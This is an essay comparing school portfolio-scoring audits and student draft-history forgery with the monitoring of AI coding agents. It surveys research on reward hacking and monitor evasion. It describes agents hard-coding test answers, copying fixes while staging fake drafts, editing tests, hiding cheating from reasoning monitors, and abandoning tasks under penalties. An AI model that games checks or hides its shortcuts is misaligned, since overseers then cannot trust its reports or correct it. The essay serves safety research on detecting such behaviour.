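Vermont's teachers had little reason to inflate their students' scores, but Kentucky's teachers had good reason to. In 1991 Kentucky began requiring writing portfolios from fourth, eighth and twelfth graders, and teachers scored the portfolios from their own schools. The scores made up about a sixth of each school's accountability index, which the state used to reward and punish schools. Cunningham reports in *Learning from Kentucky's Failed Accountability System* that teachers in schools that improved enough received up to $2,500 each, while the state could put the staff of a school "in crisis" on probation. Only nine schools ever got that label. Harp (1995), in *Ky. Student Assessments Called 'Seriously Flawed'*, reports that the state paid out $26 million in rewards that year.

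### What Kentucky's auditors found

Raters scored each portfolio as Novice (0 points), Apprentice (40), Proficient (100) or Distinguished (140). When independent readers rescored portfolios from 1992–93, the average score fell by more than 35 points. A school's average would fall by about that much if 58% of its portfolios dropped from Proficient to Apprentice.

FairTest's *Kentucky Portfolio Scoring Improves* describes a later audit of 6,592 portfolios from 100 schools. The state chose some schools because their scores looked suspicious and others at random.

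| Schools | Auditors agreed with the school's rating | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately selected | 73.1% | −10.87 |
| Randomly selected | 76.8% | −5.09 |

FairTest, an advocacy group that favours portfolios, credits training and experience for the improvement. Callahan, in *Kentucky's State-Mandated Writing Portfolios and Teacher Accountability*, gives some reason to believe this. She spent 1992–93 with the English department of one high school. The state had replaced its five-point scale with a four-point one the previous summer. One teacher attended the state's scoring workshop, then gave her colleagues three hours of training. The teachers spent about 13 minutes on each portfolio. Under these conditions, they could get many scores wrong without being dishonest.

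But the audits could have helped as well as the training. The state used them to change schools' scores, so teachers had less to gain from scoring generously once they expected somebody to check. FairTest also doesn't say how the first audit chose its schools. If it targeted suspicious ones, the fall from 35 points should be compared with 10.87, not 5.09.

### Leniency and cheating

Honest mistakes should go in both directions, and in the randomly selected schools some of them apparently did. Auditors disagreed with 23.2% of those ratings. Moving a portfolio down one category costs at least 40 points, so if every disagreement had lowered a score, the average would have fallen by at least 9.3 points. It fell by 5.09. If all the changes were by one category, auditors lowered between two and four scores for each one they raised. In the deliberately selected schools, the same calculation gives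 at least five lowered for each one raised. (This treats all schools as the same size, so the ratios are rough.)

The first pattern looks like ordinary disagreement that leans towards generosity, as when a teacher gives a borderline portfolio the higher score. The second is more one-sided, but it doesn't prove cheating. The state had picked those schools for their odd scores, and a school that had honestly misunderstood the standard would also score nearly everyone too high.

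The department Callahan studied doesn't seem to have been trying to cheat. Teachers replaced students' names with numbers, swapped portfolios they recognised and had a second person score each one. But when they doubted that a student's work was authentic, they generally "let their suspicions remain suspicions." Following up took time, and an incomplete portfolio automatically counted as Novice, which would lower the school's total. As one teacher said during training, "We are being graded, not the students." A company that evaluates its own agent before a release has a similar reason not to investigate a strange log.

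Experts disagreed about whether the scores became good enough. In 1995 a panel of testing experts told the legislature that portfolio scoring was too subjective and inconsistent, and recommended that teachers stop scoring portfolios from their own schools. Robert Linn, a panel member, later considered the accountability data reliable and praised the improved portfolio scoring, according to FairTest's *Kentucky's Assessment Program*. The Bluegrass Institute, a policy group hostile to the programme, says that every audit found significant inflation in too many cases. The gap narrowed a lot but didn't close, so both could be right.

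### Invented work and reflections

There is much less evidence of faked process in Kentucky than of inflated scores. Twelfth graders had to include two pieces from classes other than English. Several teachers in Callahan's study described talking with students who had made up a piece that another class could have assigned, or altered an English assignment to look like work for a different subject. Callahan also writes that students spent time revising "or at least recopying" old papers, and a recopied paper can easily pass for a second draft.

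This is second-hand evidence from one school, and the students were mostly faking where a piece came from, not how they had revised it. Nobody appears to have measured how often students wrote "early" drafts after the final piece, though the temptation is obvious wherever a grader asks for drafts.

Reflections are even easier to write for the grader's benefit. Kentucky's portfolios included a Letter to the Reviewer, and the teacher's handbook suggested that students discuss how they had grown, which revision strategies had helped, and what they had changed and why. A student who had hardly revised anything could use this list to write a good letter. Callahan doesn't report any false letters, though a grader would have had trouble identifying one.

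The state later moved the letter from the end of the portfolio to the beginning, so raters would read the student's account before the work. An overseer of agents should probably have the judge read the log before the agent's closing summary, because a judge that reads the summary first may interpret an ambiguous log the way the summary suggests.

Vermont had a milder problem that involved no faking. Stecher describes "rubric-driven instruction", in which teachers focused on what the portfolio rubric rewarded and neglected the broader subject. An agent could similarly learn to write a test after every edit because judges like tests, whether or not the tests check anything useful.

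### Version histories

Teachers now have a more detailed record than a folder of drafts, because Google Docs and similar programs automatically save earlier versions of a document. *Should Instructors Ask Students to Show Document Histories* (Young, 2024) describes teachers who inspect these histories for signs of AI writing, such as a large block of text that appears all at once. Some use browser extensions that replay the writing as a time-lapse video. Document histories appeal to teachers partly because detectors that judge only the finished text make too many false accusations. Even companies that sell these detectors admit that they mistake students' own writing for AI writing around 4% of the time.

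The practice has spread quickly. Grammarly told Young that users had generated more than two million reports with its tracking tool in about two months. *These teachers fight AI cheating with classes* (Tiku, 2026) reports that the director of the University of Baltimore's writing programme recommended software that replays revisions and counts edits, pastes and minutes.

In *Reviewing students' version histories for AI*, a professor who required version histories found that many students wrote assignments of about 1,500 words in an hour or two the night before the deadline, from the first sentence to the last with few edits. The best students started from an outline and spent about four hours over several days. The histories also cleared a few students the professor had suspected of misusing AI.

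Honest students can also leave suspicious histories, for example by drafting a section elsewhere and pasting it in. A teacher writing for ASCD advises students to keep every draft in one document but concedes that checking the history works badly when a student scraps everything and starts again. Other teachers object to the surveillance itself. Young quotes a professor who argues in a blog post that having to share the process would make a student self-conscious.

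Dishonest students can also leave convincing histories. Young reports that software can feed a finished AI essay into a document gradually, with false keystrokes to make the typing look authentic. Such tools had become common by 2026, and Constantin (2026) says in *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point* that they beat the detectors. The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026) reports that large technology companies and start-ups use social media to promote tools for tricking teachers. Neither article is based on a controlled test, so it is unclear how often these tools work in real classrooms.

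Even moderately good fakes make a normal-looking draft history much less informative. Suppose 20% of students copy from an AI, and 90% of honest histories show gradual writing. If only 5% of copied essays come with a gradual history, seeing one lowers the probability that the student copied from 20% to about 1%. If software raises that 5% to 80%, the probability falls only to 18%. A large paste is still a reason to question the student, but the absence of one is now only weak evidence that the student didn't copy.

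### Keystroke records

A version history shows what changed, while a keystroke log also records when the writer pressed each key. People tend to stop to think and go back to change things when they are composing, but have less reason to when they are retyping a finished text.

For *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs* (2024), Crossley, Holmes and colleagues collected 4,992 essays from paid online workers, selected 500 good ones and hired workers to retype them. A classifier that used only the keystroke logs distinguished composing from copying with 99% accuracy. People who were composing paused more before words and sentences, inserted and deleted more text, and revised more. An earlier study of short emails and a copied fable had reached only 78% accuracy.

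*Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024) cites accuracy of over 95% in another controlled experiment and over 90% in a large-scale assessment. These are good results, but even rare false alarms would lead a large school to accuse some innocent students. Unlike students who are cheating, the people who copied in Crossley and colleagues' experiment also had no reason to disguise what they were doing.

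*Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics* (Mehta, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) made the problem more realistic by including students who paraphrased AI text as they typed. Its keystroke models had F1 scores of 64% to 96%, depending on the conditions, on writers and texts that weren't in their training data. They outperformed people and detectors that used only the text, but did worse on deliberately deceptive typing.

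Detectors that rely on timing alone can miss almost all imitations of human typing. Condrey (2026), in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, found that five classifiers accepted at least 99.8% of forged typing records as human. Even a timing test strict enough to reject 16.3% of honest writers accepted 59% of the most convincing forgeries.

Even with better timing measurements, a typing log can't establish who thought of the words. If a person retypes an AI essay by hand, the log is a genuine record of a human typing.

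In *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (2026), Condrey, who works for the company Writerslogic, proposes comparing the pause before each word with how complex the text is at that point. The correlation is typically between 0.35 and 0.55 when people compose and below 0.15 when they copy. A classifier using this and six other measures had an AUC of 0.83 across several kinds of copying and imitation, which is well above guessing but too low to justify an accusation by itself. Condrey warns that the measure could misjudge people who type slowly, write in a second language, have a motor impairment or use a screen reader.

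AI agents don't type, so these timings don't apply to them, but the idea of checking the process against the content still does. Condrey's paper on forgery suggests looking for coherence across a document's revisions. For an agent, a judge could ask whether each draft makes sense given what the agent knew when it wrote it. Suppose the agent in Run C reads the official fix, then writes two failed versions of the date parser before copying it. Those failures are hard to explain as honest attempts, because the agent already had the answer. If it stages the failures before opening the fix, they look much more natural, and checking for coherence alone may not expose them.

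### Independent rescoring

Rescoring in Kentucky corrected inflated scores and gave the state an estimate of how much inflation remained. Including both randomly chosen and suspicious schools was a good design, since the suspicious ones had the worst problems but only the random ones could show what was typical. The rescoring was limited because the auditors read the same portfolios as the teachers, so an invented science assignment would look the same to both.

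The counterpart for an agent is a second judge that didn't guide the revisions, preferably run by an organisation that gains nothing from a good result. It should rescore a random sample of runs as well as the flagged ones. This can catch a lenient first judge, but a faked history may fool the second judge too.

Outside scoring is probably needed for more than portfolios. Kentucky later had school staff score their own programmes, and Bluegrass Institute's *The first Program Review audits are in* reports that an audit found a solid majority of those scores inflated.

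### Records the author can't edit

Software that simulates typing creates a false version history as it goes, so students who use it don't need to delete entries from the history Google keeps, which would be difficult. Condrey points out that hardware sealing the time of each keystroke could stop forged timings but wouldn't stop a person from retyping somebody else's essay.

This defence should work much better for agents. A student can read an AI essay on a phone, which the school's software can't monitor. An agent in a closed environment has to open a file or fetch a page to read it, and the host computer can record that. The log has to be kept where the agent can't access it, and it has to cover file reads and network requests as well as edits. With such a log, the overseer can find the moment when Run C opened the official fix, no matter how many plausible drafts surround the copying.

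A model may remember the official fix from its training, in which case the log won't show it looking the fix up. It may also work out the full solution in one step and then write a few bad drafts for show. The log would correctly record those drafts and their order, but not whether the model needed them.

### Supervised samples

Schools can compare a student's portfolio with writing the student produces under supervision. Stecher reports that in a national trial of writing portfolios, portfolio scores correlated at only 0.15 with scores on a supervised writing sample. Cunningham's figures for Kentucky show that over the six years with results, between 13% and 23% of elementary students reached Proficient or better on their portfolios, but only 2% to 5% did on supervised writing.

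Not all of the difference should be read as cheating. Portfolio writers had more time, and many had help. In Vermont, only 44% of eighth-grade teachers limited the assistance they gave with portfolio pieces. A quarter of teachers said students didn't revise their pieces at all, while a tenth said the average piece went through three revisions. The supervised tests weren't especially stable either. In Kentucky's high schools, the share of students who did well on them ranged from 1% to 23%. A large mismatch justifies looking into a student's work but doesn't establish misconduct.

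Many teachers have moved graded writing into the classroom. Gecker (2025) writes for the Associated Press that take-home essays are becoming obsolete because teachers think assigning them invites cheating.

With an agent, the overseer can make a fairer comparison by repeating *the same task* with the suspected shortcut removed. Cursor did this when it reran a benchmark without the project history and with most internet access blocked. For the date parser, the overseer could delete the official fix and run the agent 20 more times from the start. If nearly all of the new runs repair the parser, the agent probably could have done the work without copying. If none do, its earlier pass is weak evidence of its ability. Either way, the agent still copied in the original run, and the comparison is less useful if it realises that the new runs are a test.

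### Questions about the work

The professor who required version histories warned students that they might have to discuss their work in person. Some students who had broken the course's AI rules doubled down when confronted, and received a misconduct referral for the added dishonesty. So questioning can lead to further lies as well as confessions. The evidence is too thin to say how often an oral examination identifies copied work.

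Asking students to explain their work makes sense because someone who copied an essay often doesn't understand it. That assumption is much weaker for agents, since a capable model can read the official fix for the date parser and explain it as well as the person who wrote it. A good explanation would therefore show that the agent understands the code, but not that it came up with the fix itself.

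A small new task is a better test. The overseer could remove the project history and ask the agent to make the parser accept "7 Mar 2026" as well. An agent that copied the repair without understanding it may struggle, but one that copied and understood it will not, so the overseer still has to check the log to find out who wrote the original repair.

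## What happens when agents are trained on judgements of their process

Reading an agent's log after a run doesn't change the agent, but using the verdict to set its reward in training does, and this also changes the behaviour the monitor has to detect. The agent may stop taking shortcuts, or it may keep taking them in a form the monitor doesn't detect. Both lower the monitor's suspicion score, so which one the agent learns depends largely on which is easier to learn.

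Kentucky's teachers had a motive to score generously, but an agent can learn to earn high scores without a motive, because training strengthens whatever behavior scored well, whether or not the agent ever reasons about the monitor.

### The penalised reward

Developers usually put a monitor into training by subtracting its score from the reward for the task:

*R*′ = *R* − λψ

Here *R* is the task reward, ψ is the monitor's suspicion score from 0 to 1, and λ is a weight the developer chooses. Suppose the date-parser agent earns 1 for passing the visible test and 0 for failing it, and the monitor gives the scores in this table:

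| Attempt | Task reward | Monitor's score | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest repair | 1 | 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.90 |
| Special case (Run B) | 1 | 0.90 | 0.55 | −0.80 |
| Honest failure | 0 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.20 |

At the lower weight, the special case loses almost half its reward but still scores well above an honest failure. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training method used in most of the experiments below, the agent makes several attempts at the same problem, and training strengthens the ones that score above the group's average. If the agent can't yet solve the problem, the group contains only failures and shortcuts, so training reinforces the shortcuts even though the monitor caught them.

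A shortcut that passes the test ranks below an honest failure only if

λ > 1 / (ψ₁ − ψ₀)

where ψ₁ is the monitor's score for the shortcut and ψ₀ is its score for the honest failure. In the table, λ has to exceed 1/(0.9 − 0.1) = 1.25. A less certain monitor that scored them 0.6 and 0.4 would need a weight above 5, which would also punish honest work more severely whenever the monitor was wrong.

Missed shortcuts cause a similar problem. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) describe a run in which a correct answer earned 3 points and correct formatting earned 0.5. Their monitor caught 90% of shortcuts and took away 3 points each time. A shortcut therefore earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average, while most wrong answers earned 0.5, and the model learned to cheat. They calculate that a penalty of 4 would have lowered a shortcut's average reward to −0.1, but it would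 also have taken more points from every honest solution the monitor flagged by mistake.

### Reasoning text as evidence and as a target

The best-known experiment on this problem comes from OpenAI's March 2025 paper *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues first tested monitors that only observed. They had GPT-4o read the runs of a much stronger model during its training on coding tasks. The stronger model had discovered two shortcuts that worked in nearly every task, one of which ended the program before all the tests had run.

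A monitor that saw only actions and outputs caught 60% of these shortcuts, while one that also saw the reasoning text caught 95%. For the early exit alone, the figures were 40% and 93%. The researchers could identify both shortcuts afterwards with a simple text search, so the comparison is reliable for those two, but it provides little evidence about shortcuts that both monitors missed.

Baker and colleagues then made a monitor's judgement part of the reward for a less advanced agent. The agent could edit the tests, although it was told not to. The researchers counted a run as cheating if its code passed all the tests but failed at least one after they undid the agent's changes to the tests. Without the monitor in the reward, the agent cheated more and more, but it wrote about this so openly that a monitor reading only the reasoning text caught nearly all of it.

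With the monitor in the reward, the agent had to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. Early in training this was a clear improvement, with more honest solutions and no more cheating. By the end, the agent still solved more problems honestly and cheated less than the one trained without the monitor. But it continued to cheat at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In one example, the agent discussed possible fixes and files to check in its reasoning, then edited a test so that it passed trivially.

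A monitor that also saw the agent's edits would probably have caught shortcuts this simple, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence about reasoning text, which an agent can rewrite without changing its actions, than about action logs.

### What later experiments found

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) found that training a model against a monitor that sees only its output can still lead to reasoning that hides bad behaviour. The paper gives two explanations. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise the habit to its reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both. The paper proposes a remedy for each cause. An earlier version of the work, *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT (research note)*, found the same effect in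 toy tasks, even when the suppressed information was relevant to the task.

Other work suggests that hiding isn't inevitable. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) cites a study by Taufeeque and colleagues in which models trained against activation monitors sometimes became honest and sometimes learned to evade. The result depended on the detector's strength, the penalty's size, and how far training let the model move from its starting point.

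Zhou and Tao's results show that a low monitor score is weak evidence of which of these has happened. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on coding problems with one visible test, which the model could pass by hard-coding the answer. Two of their monitors cut the reasoning off early and checked whether the model already gave its eventual answer, much like Wang and colleagues' early-answering detector. Before training, both distinguished shortcuts from honest work moderately well, with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.73.

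Each monitor then set the penalty in three training runs that differed only in their random seeds. The median monitor score was zero at the end of all six runs. But the share of attempts that passed the visible test and failed a hidden one was 9% to 16% in three runs and 88% to 94% in the other three. Many of the models that cheated had learned to start with generic planning and commit to the shortcut after the point where the monitor stopped reading.

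A third monitor, which read activations, gave scores near zero from the first recorded step. The researchers had tested it at one position in the text and then used it at another, where it didn't work. In every run that used this monitor, at least 95% of attempts passed the visible test but failed a hidden one. An overseer who looked only at the scores could have mistaken the failed monitor for a complete success. The hidden tests exposed the problem because they were not part of the reward.

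### HackTrace's training experiment

The detectors in *HackTrace* were very accurate on existing runs, and *HackTrace* also tested how well they worked as training penalties. It trained Qwen3-8B for 120 steps in the setting with read-only tests, where the prompt allowed hard-coded answers, so the model quickly learned to cheat. The results come from 60 problems the model hadn't trained on. The table covers penalties from detectors that read the model's activations as it wrote.

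| Weight of the penalty | Passing solutions that cheated | Attempts that passed honestly |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82–91% | 5–8% |
| 2 or 10 | 1–5% | 27–32% |
| 1 | 30% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 10% |

The penalty removed the cheating and also led the model to solve several times as many problems honestly, though honest solutions weren't always correct. Under the strong penalties, about 16–19% of attempts passed honestly and also passed the hidden tests, compared with 3–6% without a penalty.

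The two weakest penalties were tested in a harder setting, where some training problems had incorrect visible tests that only a shortcut could pass. At a weight of 0.5, the detector gave successful shortcuts an average score of 0.88 and failed attempts 0.16, so their total rewards were 0.56 and −0.08. The model could therefore earn the most reward on those problems by cheating, even though the detector clearly distinguished shortcuts from failed attempts. Strong penalties worked in this setting too.

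The inequality for λ is only a rough guide to what happens over time. At a weight of 1, a detected shortcut still earned slightly more than a failure, yet cheating fell to zero in the six runs that the researchers continued to between 260 and 360 steps. A developer who had stopped at step 120 would have judged this weight too harshly. At a weight of 0.5, cheating rose to 95% in the five runs continued to 240 steps.

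The detector that relied on word patterns was easier to evade. At a weight of 10, its AUC on the model's own passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240, so it usually rated shortcuts as *less* suspicious than honest code. Cheating returned to 46% of passing solutions in training. The model had changed the wording around its shortcuts but kept the shortcuts, and an activation detector not used in this training still flagged 96% of them.

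An overseer may not need access to activations, however. *HackTrace* also trained a model against the simple classifier with 22 features of the final files and tests. The model didn't learn to evade it within 240 steps, and only 1.2% of passing solutions cheated. A set of seven features was less effective, with 10.5% cheating at 120 steps. What the detector measures seems to matter more than whether it reads text or activations. An agent can easily delete a suspicious comment, but if it hard-codes a test's expected output, it usually has to put that output somewhere in the code.

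### Agents that stop submitting work

An agent can also avoid a penalty by not doing the task. The clearest example comes from the *HackTrace* detector that asks the model whether it responded truthfully. At a weight of 10, the penalty averaged 1.99 points on honest passing solutions late in training, though a pass earned only 1 point. In ten runs trained with this penalty, cheating was almost absent, but the share of attempts with no solution rose from 41% at step 120 to 90% at step 360.

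The detectors that read the model's activations as it wrote code caused much less of this, although one of their ten matching runs also ended with almost nothing but empty submissions. Retraining the truthfulness detector on more complete labels prevented the general collapse, so the fault was in that version of the detector. An agent that revises its work might similarly make fewer changes and avoid unusual approaches, because every extra action gives the monitor something to flag. A developer should therefore track how many tasks the agent completes honestly as well as how much it cheats.

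The experiment has other limits. The models were small, though a 120-step repetition with Qwen3-14B gave a similar result, cutting the share of passing solutions that cheated from 96% to 4%. No run lasted more than 360 steps, and a stronger model or longer training might defeat detectors that worked here. Because the prompt permitted shortcuts, the experiment doesn't show how a penalty would affect a model that cheats despite instructions not to.

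### Auditing whole runs during training

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) comes closer to judging an agent by its history. The Qwen Team trained a coding agent, Qwen-Turbo, on tasks from real software projects. They had removed later changes from the projects' histories and blocked network access where a task didn't need it, but the agent still retrieved material containing the solution in 4.3% of runs. Of those runs, 72% passed, compared with 60% of runs overall.

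Their monitor recorded the agent's commands, network access, file use and final code, then compared the record with a list of suspicious patterns. A match reduced the reward. After each training period, an AI reviewer examined a sample of runs, especially those that had passed or triggered the monitor, and the team added recurring new shortcuts to the list. Run C would probably lose reward under this system because it opened the official fix.

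These are the average results on three versions of SWE-bench:

| Share of runs | Trained without the monitor | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered the monitor | 37.8% | 1.3% |
| Passed and triggered the monitor | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed without triggering it | 40.2% | 60.5% |

The last two rows add up to a total pass rate of 68.8% without the monitor and 61.1% with it. An overseer who checked only the final code would have concluded that the monitor made the agent worse.

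The figures may be too favourable, because the monitor that set the penalties also counted the shortcuts. If the agent had found a shortcut that wasn't on the list, runs that used it would appear in the bottom row as clean passes. Updating the list reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A better check would be to rerun the trained agent without access to the known solutions, as Cursor did in its audit, and see whether the 60.5% figure drops.

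### Penalties, screening and permission

Wong and colleagues compared several uses of a monitor in a simpler setting, where Qwen3-4B solved programming problems and could overwrite the function that ran the tests. Nobody told the model about this loophole, and before training it tried to cheat 0.09% of the time. After 200 steps of ordinary training, it cheated 79% of the time. This result complements *HackTrace* because the prompt never encouraged the shortcut.

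They tested three remedies, with three training runs for each version:

- A **penalty** takes reward away from attempts that the monitor flags.
- **Screening** leaves flagged attempts out of training altogether.
- **Inoculation prompting** encourages the shortcut during training, in the hope that the model won't take it once the encouragement is gone.

With a perfect monitor, the penalty reduced cheating to about zero and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Both produced models that programmed better than those trained in an environment without the loophole. Screening was slightly less effective because it allowed correct solutions that included attempts to overwrite the tests, so the model kept practising these attempts. Inoculation prompting protected only modestly, and its results varied a lot between runs.

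Penalties based on an imperfect monitor could still prevent cheating. A monitor that read activations was right about 80% of the time during training, but the agent didn't learn to cheat in any of the three runs. An artificial monitor that was right 90% of the time did worse, with cheating averaging 15% because of one bad run. The artificial monitor made its mistakes at random, so a real monitor that makes more mistakes may be safer if it reliably catches the behaviour that leads to cheating. Three runs per version are too few to confirm this.

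A language-model judge was right only about half the time, but it caught roughly 85–95% of shortcuts. Using it as a penalty protected against cheating but left the models considerably worse at programming. When the same judge screened attempts, models learned to cheat in two of the three runs. Wong and colleagues also noticed that monitors became about 16 percentage points less accurate during the runs that ended in cheating, and that the models' responses had changed in ways that made them harder to judge. There were too few such runs to establish that the models had learned to evade the monitors.

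### Should some monitors stay out of training?

Baker and colleagues recommend keeping strong training pressure off the reasoning text, even if this means a less capable model or one that costs more to run. They call this tradeoff a monitorability tax. In return, the developer keeps a source of evidence that the agent hasn't learned to manipulate. Their openly cheating agent was worse than the one trained against the monitor, but a developer could read its reasoning, find the loophole and close it. The agent trained against the monitor looked better but gave the developer much less to investigate.

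Developers who refuse to train on a monitor's verdicts can lose a lot of performance. When Baker and colleagues used the monitor only to reject finished solutions, the openly cheating agent, halfway through training, often failed to produce a single acceptable solution in 32 attempts. Such developers also give up the gains in honest work that both *HackTrace* and Wong and colleagues found, unless they can close the loopholes another way.

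The Qwen Team argue for continued training with monitors that developers keep improving, because no fixed reward stays effective as agents become more capable. The word-pattern detector's failure fits this view. The activation detectors in *HackTrace* lasted 360 steps without an update, but that isn't long enough to refute the team's argument.

These positions are easier to reconcile if the developer treats action logs and reasoning text differently. An agent penalised for a forbidden download that appears in a complete log has to stop downloading the file, or get it in a way the monitor doesn't recognise. If the penalty depends on the reasoning text instead, the agent only has to stop mentioning the download. So it seems reasonable to penalise clear violations in the log and leave the reasoning text out of the reward. The developer would still need to check whether the reasoning was becoming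 less informative, since training on outputs alone can have that effect.

Drafts are more like reasoning text than a log of downloads, because an agent can stage them without changing its final output. None of the experiments above rewarded an agent for appearing to respond thoughtfully to feedback, so we don't know how soon that reward would lead to staged drafts. The results on reasoning text are a good reason to keep a score for how an agent revises out of the reward until somebody has tested it.

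Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a third approach, which is to train the reasoning text to be informative without using a monitor's verdict. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt earns

(1/*L*) · log [*p* / *p̄*]

Here *p* is the probability of the attempt's output given its own reasoning, *p̄* is the average probability of that output given the reasoning from each attempt in the group, and *L* is the output's length. Suppose there are four attempts, and one output has a probability of 0.8 given its own reasoning and 0.2 given the reasoning from each of the other three. Then *p̄* is 0.35, and the logarithm is about 0.83. If the reasoning were generic enough to fit every attempt equally well, the logarithm would be zero. The method also limits how much the output following a given piece of reasoning can change, which discourages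 the model from inventing a private code.

They tried this on a small coding model that they had trained to cheat and to hide the cheating from a monitor that read its reasoning. The monitor's detection rate rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Training the model just to write more gave a detection rate of 3.9%. This is encouraging as a fix, but the monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating. The method can also make the reasoning more informative by changing the model's behaviour, so it doesn't necessarily reveal what the model was already doing.

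Whatever a developer trains on, it makes sense to keep at least one good check out of the reward, such as hidden tests or a different kind of monitor. Such checks exposed the evasion in both *HackTrace* and Zhou and Tao's experiment. But a check can influence training even if it never sets a reward. Baker and colleagues point out that if developers fix only the loopholes a monitor finds, they may gradually favour the ones it can't find. The same could happen if a developer trains ten agents and releases the one with the lowest suspicion score on the reserved monitor, because that agent may be the best at avoiding detection. The developer would then need another check that had played no part in the choice.
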